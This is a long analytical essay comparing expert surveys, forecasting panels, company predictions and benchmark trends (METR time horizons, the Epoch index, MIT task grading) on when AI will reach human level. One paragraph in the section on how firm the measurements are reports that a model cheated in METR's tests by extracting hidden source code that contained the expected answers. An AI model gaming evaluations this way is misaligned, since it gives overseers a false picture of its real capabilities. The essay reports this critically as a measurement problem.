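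The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before asking when full automation would happen, AI Impacts asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and to estimate when that would happen. Respondents who have just pictured a machine replacing a midwife or a judge have a hard case in mind. The HLMI question covers every task without naming a particularly difficult one, and respondents may just imagine a very capable computer. They may also find it hard to ignore adoption when asked about jobs, despite instructions to do so. AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking some respondents about full automation without the preceding questions.

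The 2042 and 2098 dates answer nearly the same question, so the gap between them makes both less trustworthy. A headline that gives only 2042 leaves out the later answer. *2022 ai expert survey results* says that its headline date "biasedly" excludes the labour answers. A combined curve would reach 50% between 2042 and 2098, depending on how much weight each question received. The surveys are better evidence of which way opinion is shifting, since both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

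The median respondent in the 2023 round saw only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this absurd, because a machine that can do everything better than a person, by quite different means, would be vastly better from the start. Respondents did not strictly contradict themselves, since HLMI need only be slightly better and cheaper than people. But the 10% figure fits awkwardly with another median from the same round, a roughly even chance that AI-run research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

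### Bestsellers and hit songs

AI Impacts also asks about particular tasks, including creative ones. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could make a machine do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers in 2016 expected machines to be able to write high-school essays by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. The 2019 respondents were more optimistic than the 2016 group about machines producing a song good enough for the Top 40.

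By 2023 the list had grown to 39 tasks. Each respondent estimated dates for four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. These included producing new songs that listeners could not tell from real ones by artists such as Taylor Swift and, as Pillay (2024) reported in *TIME*, writing a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list. The forecast date for a bestseller had thus moved earlier by well over a decade since 2016, while the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across those years had moved later.

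Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 tasks included in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This suggests that the HLMI date depends heavily on a general impression of the field. A researcher could still defend the combination, for example by saying that ChatGPT showed one method working on many tasks at once.

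These forecasts have little bearing on whether machines will depict human life in a novel or song without human input, because a model trained on every novel in print, or given a publisher's outline, could still pass the test.

Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance of "moderate" progress by 2030, with high-quality AI-written novels and semi-autonomous research laboratories. They gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress, with systems that could produce work worthy of a Grammy or a Pulitzer and do years of research in days.

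Even in the rapid case, the economists expected 59.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, against about 61.9% now. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, adds that economic growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels last seen around the Second World War. The economists evidently expect companies to take much longer to replace people than laboratories take to show that AI can do the work. AI Impacts excludes that delay by asking about feasibility.

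### Criticisms and the surveyors' replies

Much of the public criticism of AI Impacts concerns its questions about human extinction. For instance, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* responded to headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Several of the objections apply equally to the forecast dates, and Grace answers them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The low response rate is an obvious weakness, since 85% of the people invited in 2023 and 90% of those invited in 2024 did not reply. Grace argues that this is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but implied a rate of only about 10% for very large mailings, and a similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. This shows that AI Impacts ran its surveys competently, but a normal response rate can still produce an unrepresentative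 sample.

Her evidence about who replied is more helpful. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", which gave people little reason to accept or refuse based on their opinions. AI Impacts paid $50 for a completed survey, and 95% of those who answered any question finished it. It also looked up details of many people who had not replied. Researchers with a first degree from an Asian university expect HLMI sooner but were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, so correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier. Women were only 66% as likely to take part, but they made up about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower participation could not change the result much.

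In Grace's best check on enthusiasm, respondents who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines reported the same median risk of extinction, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce that figure, but the check does not cover the HLMI date, which people excited about AI could still have made earlier.

Funding is another concern, because AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, whose members tend to expect powerful AI. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. The questions are also public. Their wording has stayed almost the same since 2016, so a slanted question could skew the answers in every round but would not easily explain why the forecast dates changed between rounds.

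Portfolio reports that the researchers think people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The survey may therefore miss many of the people who see new systems first.

Publishing in AI also probably does not make someone a good forecaster. Predicting the year of HLMI requires judgements about investment, chips and politics as well as the research skill needed to publish at NeurIPS. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are not forecasting experts. Grace adds that their answers differ so widely that each person must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group as a whole could still be more accurate. Later events have tested some of the predictions about single tasks, but not yet the date for HLMI.

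Grace defends the surveys on the grounds that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rushes or restrains a technology is betting on some view of the future, and she would rather it drew on the guesses of many informed people than on one official's unstated assumption. That is a fair reason to run the surveys, though not to plan around 2042 in particular, and she agrees that people should treat the numbers as rough estimates.

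### Forecasting panels and websites

For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, AI counts as AGI only if it beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

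These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the dates by which the panel's estimates imply even odds. An 80% chance of arrival this century, with half of that probability falling by 2050, implies about a 40% chance by 2050. The chance would reach 50% some years later, when 62.5% of the conditional probability had accumulated. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it shows why 2050 is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2042. The institute's definition of AGI also excludes manual work, so the panel expects a later date for a target that is in one respect easier.

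Critics can also object that the experts are predicting what other panellists will say, because a majority vote of the panel decides when AGI has arrived. The institute needs some rule, and this one is workable, but a forecaster who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks colleagues will deny it until 2045 should answer 2045. The panel's membership could also change, and a new majority might declare that AGI had arrived even though the machines had not changed.

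Researchers are divided about what AI still lacks, which suggests that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived could be a serious problem. In the small October 2026 poll that Playtech describes, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it had arrived or would arrive within five years. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon.

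*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* found that in 2017, specialists in AI and robotics typically expected human-level machines decades later than non-experts did. The order is now reversed on the institute's panel, where the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, the median member of the public expected generative AI to assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the median expert expected 18%. The same experts expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies did.

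Volunteers on Metaculus, a website that combines their predictions, expect earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The tests for the weak version include a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. For the stronger version, a system must pass a long conversation test with expert judges, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a model car. These tests make the result easier to judge than a vote of panellists would, but a system could pass all of them and still be worse than people at most jobs. The volunteers also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be more interested in predicting it.

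### People who build the systems

Company leaders usually give the earliest dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *The Decoder* reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028.

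None of these dates is for HLMI. OpenAI's is a goal the company set itself, and Clark's concerns only AI research. Some researchers outside company management also expect AI research to change soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and adds that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within the next few years. Others who have worked at these companies are more cautious, including Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

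Company heads have an interest in predicting early dates, because investors fund data centres in the expectation of large returns and the prospect of building AGI helps to recruit staff. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind raised the issue in an interview about AI risk, encouraging viewers to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Salesmanship does not explain everything they say, since Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow development and Altman agreed. Company heads also see unreleased models and internal results, so their forecasts may contain real information that is hard to separate from their interests.

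Anthropic's employees are almost as optimistic as its leaders. In August 2026 the company polled 1,334 of them, while Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Staff thought AI would be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers thought it would be able to do 28% of theirs. Part of this difference may reflect experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. But people who doubt that AI will advance much are less likely to join Anthropic, and its employees may own shares in the company.

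In the same poll, 95% of the staff predicted that Anthropic would employ more people a year later, which suggests they did not expect to become unnecessary soon.

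## Forecasts drawn from measured trends

Some forecasters measure what AI systems can already do, fit a line to the results and extend it, rather than surveying people about what they expect. This method requires a measure of ability, a rate of growth, and a threshold score at which AI would count as having surpassed people. The threshold is usually the weakest part of the forecast, although the rate gets most of the attention.

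### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need; an AI agent is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's tests "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

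METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of tasks and tests AI agents on them. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people took 2, 3 and 9 hours, the length would be 3.8 hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

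METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 give an h of about 12 hours and imply a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then about 70 minutes.

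A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
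| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimated growth rate depends on the start date of the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon, the length of the tasks AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the full series. But the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold, and one that doubles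 every 89 days grows 17-fold.

Other estimates of the recent doubling time are close to four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute. METR's latest update does not show a slowdown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised the chart in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

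### How firm the measurements are

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its figures up to mid-2026. The January set had 228 tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Changing the tasks also changed the results. GPT-5's horizon was 55% higher on the new set than on the old one, while the original GPT-4's was 35% lower.

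In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the table for Opus 4.5 and earlier models predate the correction. The same post shows how sensitive the method is. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though it would have performed better. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Excluding the tasks that METR has published reduces the estimate to about seven hours.

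Cheating made the time horizon even harder to measure when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model exploited faults in the tests, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

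The growth since 2023 is far too large to be a measurement artefact, because no plausible correction would reduce 12 hours to four minutes. The position of the newest model is much less certain, and an error of a factor of two there would shift a forecast by one doubling time, which is three to six months.

### Extending the line

A working month is about 167 hours. To reach that from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 10.4, or about 3.4 doublings. The table below shows how many months it would take to reach this horizon and two longer ones. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

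| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days | 4 months, then shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 13.5 | 22 | 12 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 45 | 21 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 30 | 41 | 66 | 26 |

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026. Counting from then, models would reach a time horizon of one working month in about March 2027, June 2027 or March 2028 at the three constant rates. But the model's 16-hour horizon was a lower bound because of limits in the test tasks. If its true horizon was 24 hours, the wait for a one-month horizon at four months per doubling would fall from 13.5 months to about 11.

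The November figures allow a rough check. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a horizon of one working week, or 40 hours. At 196 days per doubling, a horizon of 16 hours in May would have reached 40 only in early 2027, so the slow rate looks wrong unless Mythos's horizon was really 24 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it would reach a working month in about April 2027.

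All these dates are for a 50% success rate. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon, and METR finds that the two grow at similar rates. If that ratio held, models would need another 3.3 doublings to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, which would take 13 more months at four months per doubling, and higher success rates would take longer.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

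Time horizons come from a single set of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then chooses the numbers so that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the results that models actually obtained. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Since most models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can compare two models that have never taken the same one.

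GPT-4 scores about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167, according to Epoch. The top score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. This supports METR's finding of faster growth since 2024, but the acceleration in both may not extend beyond programming and mathematics. Epoch cautions that the acceleration it found is concentrated in those fields, where software can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

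The index ranks models well, but it has no set endpoint, and a gain of 15 points near the top may not add as much useful ability as 15 points lower down, because the scale depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

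### Text tasks from across the economy

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, tested a much wider range of work. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and kept the tasks (about 63%) for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned each task into short, self-contained examples, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them.

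People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 gradings. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

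Success fell much more slowly with task length than in METR's tests. The fitted curve gives a 68% chance of acceptable work on a ten-minute task and 55% on one that takes nearly 17 hours. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data, the chance would fall from 68% to about 20% over the same range. They think the difference is most likely due to the kind of work, since a program with one bug may fail completely, while a memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable.

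The steeper slope suggests that a model can go from failing at tasks of a given length to succeeding at them within about a year. With the shallower slope, models would improve gradually at all tasks, giving workers more warning.

The curve is so shallow that doubling a task's length lowers the chance of success by only about two percentage points. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend but amounts to a gain of roughly nine percentage points a year in the success rate. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

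AI's success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to just over 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, which raised the odds of success from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. If the odds kept growing by the same factor every five quarters, they would reach nearly 14 to 1 by the autumn of 2030, a success rate of 93%. Mertens and colleagues project a 2030 success rate of 88% to 97% for acceptable work, depending on task length, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average person's. They regard this projection as an upper bound, because growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow.

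This is the broadest evidence that the trend extends beyond software, but the design favours the models. One language model selected the tasks, another wrote them, and every prompt gave all the information needed in about 150 words. Real work often begins with finding that information. The graders also did not score any answers written by people, so nobody knows how often an experienced worker would have earned a 9.

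The study also included writing and design jobs. In the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media category, 57% of answers were acceptable, though the prompts again supplied the facts.

### From trends to an automated coder and beyond

The AI Futures Project uses trends like these to forecast much larger changes. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI that takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The forecasters extended the trend in METR's time horizon to the length at which they judged AI could do all of a leading company's programming. They saw a substantial chance that each doubling would take less time than the last. They then estimated how much automated programmers would speed up research. In Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the forecasters estimate that progress has since run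 at about two-thirds of the pace they expected.

In December 2025 the project replaced this method with the AI Futures Model, a simulation run many times with different values for its uncertain inputs. It uses projections of compute and research staff to calculate "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model then uses METR's data to estimate the time horizon from effective compute. When the horizon passes a chosen threshold, the simulation assumes that an automated coder exists, meaning an AI that can do all the programming in an AI company. Even before then, partly automated programming speeds up experiments, which improve the algorithms and raise effective compute further.

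After the automated coder, progress depends mainly on what the forecasters call research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. As this skill improves, the simulation reaches a superhuman AI researcher, then a system at least as good as top experts at all digital work, and finally superintelligence. These later stages rely on a feedback loop like the one Eth and Davidson modelled.

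Isshiki (一色), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports median forecasts from December 2025 of May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than the earlier forecast. Isshiki attributes the delay to physical limits in the new model, such as electricity and chip shortages and slow data centre construction. The forecasters had also become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the programming.

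The waiting times in the table depend heavily on two of the model's assumptions, the threshold and whether doublings get shorter. At four months per doubling, requiring a horizon of ten working years instead of one adds 13 months, and no experiment has established which threshold is right. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, a horizon of ten years arrives 15 months sooner than at a constant rate, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a fixed date.

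METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

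METR's small pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task with a measurable result, so it doesn't show how much faster a whole laboratory would work.

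After the report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He presents this as a disagreement with the project, whose forecasters evidently put it at 50% or higher. In about a year and a half, the group's central expectation for automated AI research has gone from 2027 to the early 2030s and back. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but swings this large show that the measured trend does little to determine the date. Sarma and colleagues found that influential models of this kind lack independent validation, and recommend that outsiders test the models' core assumptions and compare their predictions with events.

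### From software to most tasks

A trend in software supports the claim that AI will outperform people at most tasks only if other kinds of work follow a similar trend. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked for such trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found that time horizons were growing exponentially there too, though the data were less robust and the horizons differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

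That spread implies long delays for some kinds of work. If the horizon for one kind of work is a thousand times shorter than for software and grows at the same rate, that work lags by ten doublings, which is 40 months at four months each and more than five years at 196 days each. If its horizon grows more slowly, the lag increases. HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the slowest kind of work. Neither the Epoch index nor the MIT study measures physical labour.

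AI already appears to lag on work that requires judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the AI Futures Model because designing a useful test is close to what its forecasters mean by research taste.

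METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often connected, involve other people and have goals that change along the way. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or a contractor, not someone who knows the project, and says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. The length of the real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record, but these forecasts expect AI to automate this kind of work first.

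Predicting benchmark scores accurately doesn't show that a forecaster can predict when AI will outperform people at every cognitive task. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for such AI. He notes that, naively, this would put it on track for 2030. But participants who expected it by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later, so their accuracy gave little reason to prefer the earlier dates or the later ones.

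## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have predicted human-level AI since the field began, and many of their deadlines have passed. Checking the expired predictions helps show how far to trust those still open.

### Predictions that came too early

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, told their funder to expect "a significant advance" from ten people working for two months, as Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"* recounts. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but by 1985 they could do very little of it. Simon and Allen Newell also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

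In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would read scans better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports projections that the number of radiologists will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. In a June 2026 interview Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed the staff. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans, whereas most radiologists do much else.

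Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of such claims, marks this "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. By the end of 2025, AI could beat most people at mathematics but could still fail at simple office tasks.

Simon's and Musk's misses are weaker evidence than they look that forecasters expect human-level AI too soon. Until machines can do everything people can, only predictions that set too early a date can be shown to be wrong. A 1965 prediction that it would take 200 years can't be judged yet. Any list of failed predictions will therefore lean towards optimism, whether human-level AI is five years away or fifty. Predictions about narrower tasks are more useful because AI can already do some of those tasks, so forecasts can be shown to have been too late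 as well as too early.

### The 2016 milestones

The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers to forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the exact wording of each task, which matters a good deal when checking the forecasts.

| Task | Standard | Even odds by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Good enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
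| Laundry | As well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Translation | About as well as an untrained bilingual person, for most texts and popular languages | 2024 | Probably met |
| School history essay | High grades, and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Probably met in 2023 |
| Truck driving | Better and more cheaply than human drivers | 2027 | Open |
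| Putnam mathematics competition | As well as the best human entrants | 2050 | Apparently met in 2025 |
| Mathematics research | Routinely produces and proves theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Open, with large recent claims |

The essay forecast was about three years too late. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement US history exam, an American high-school exam that includes essays. The translation forecast is harder to judge. The 2024 findings of WMT, an annual contest for translation systems, are subtitled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, but the contest's standard was higher than that of an untrained bilingual.

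The forecast date for truck driving is about a year away. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat, but put an observer back in it within weeks at the truck maker's request. Success on one Texas motorway would not show that a machine could do all of a truck driver's job.

The largest error was in mathematics. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best student scored 90. If that result is correct, the date the researchers predicted was about 25 years too late.

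Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved ten, when the researchers' answers implied about nine. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given, *p*, and the outcome, *o* (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not):

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The researchers scored 0.21, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Levermore calls this fairly good, and found that making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter would have worsened the score.

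But someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 31% chance, the share that AI actually achieved, would also have scored 0.21. The researchers were right about how much progress AI would make overall, but much less accurate about which tasks it would achieve. Levermore's rounding gave only a 10% chance to six of the ten tasks that AI achieved, though it pushed probabilities down and so was somewhat harsh on the researchers. He found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

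The result also depends on when the forecasts were checked. Levermore published two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. In a note to the version on the discussion site LessWrong, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he explained that his criteria excluded the model. Counting the school essay as achieved would by itself have raised the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

### Forecasts made since 2022

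Most errors in more recent forecasts of AI ability came from expecting progress to be slower than it was. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had an answer. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one other technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

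Epoch AI reviewed the 2025 survey that Lifland discussed, in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year. Most were enthusiasts the organisers reached through social media and a newsletter.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
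| Cybench, cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

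The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it seems because, by Eli Lifland's figures, about two-thirds of the participants answered the survey after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was slightly higher than 87%, the share of problems that at least one model had solved in Epoch's own tests.

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about revenue. The organisers had given participants an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

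*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters estimated how quickly each measure had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule. Averaging across categories gives an overall pace of 0.65. Averaging the individual predictions gives 0.75, because seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters prefer the lower number because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how fast computing power will grow.

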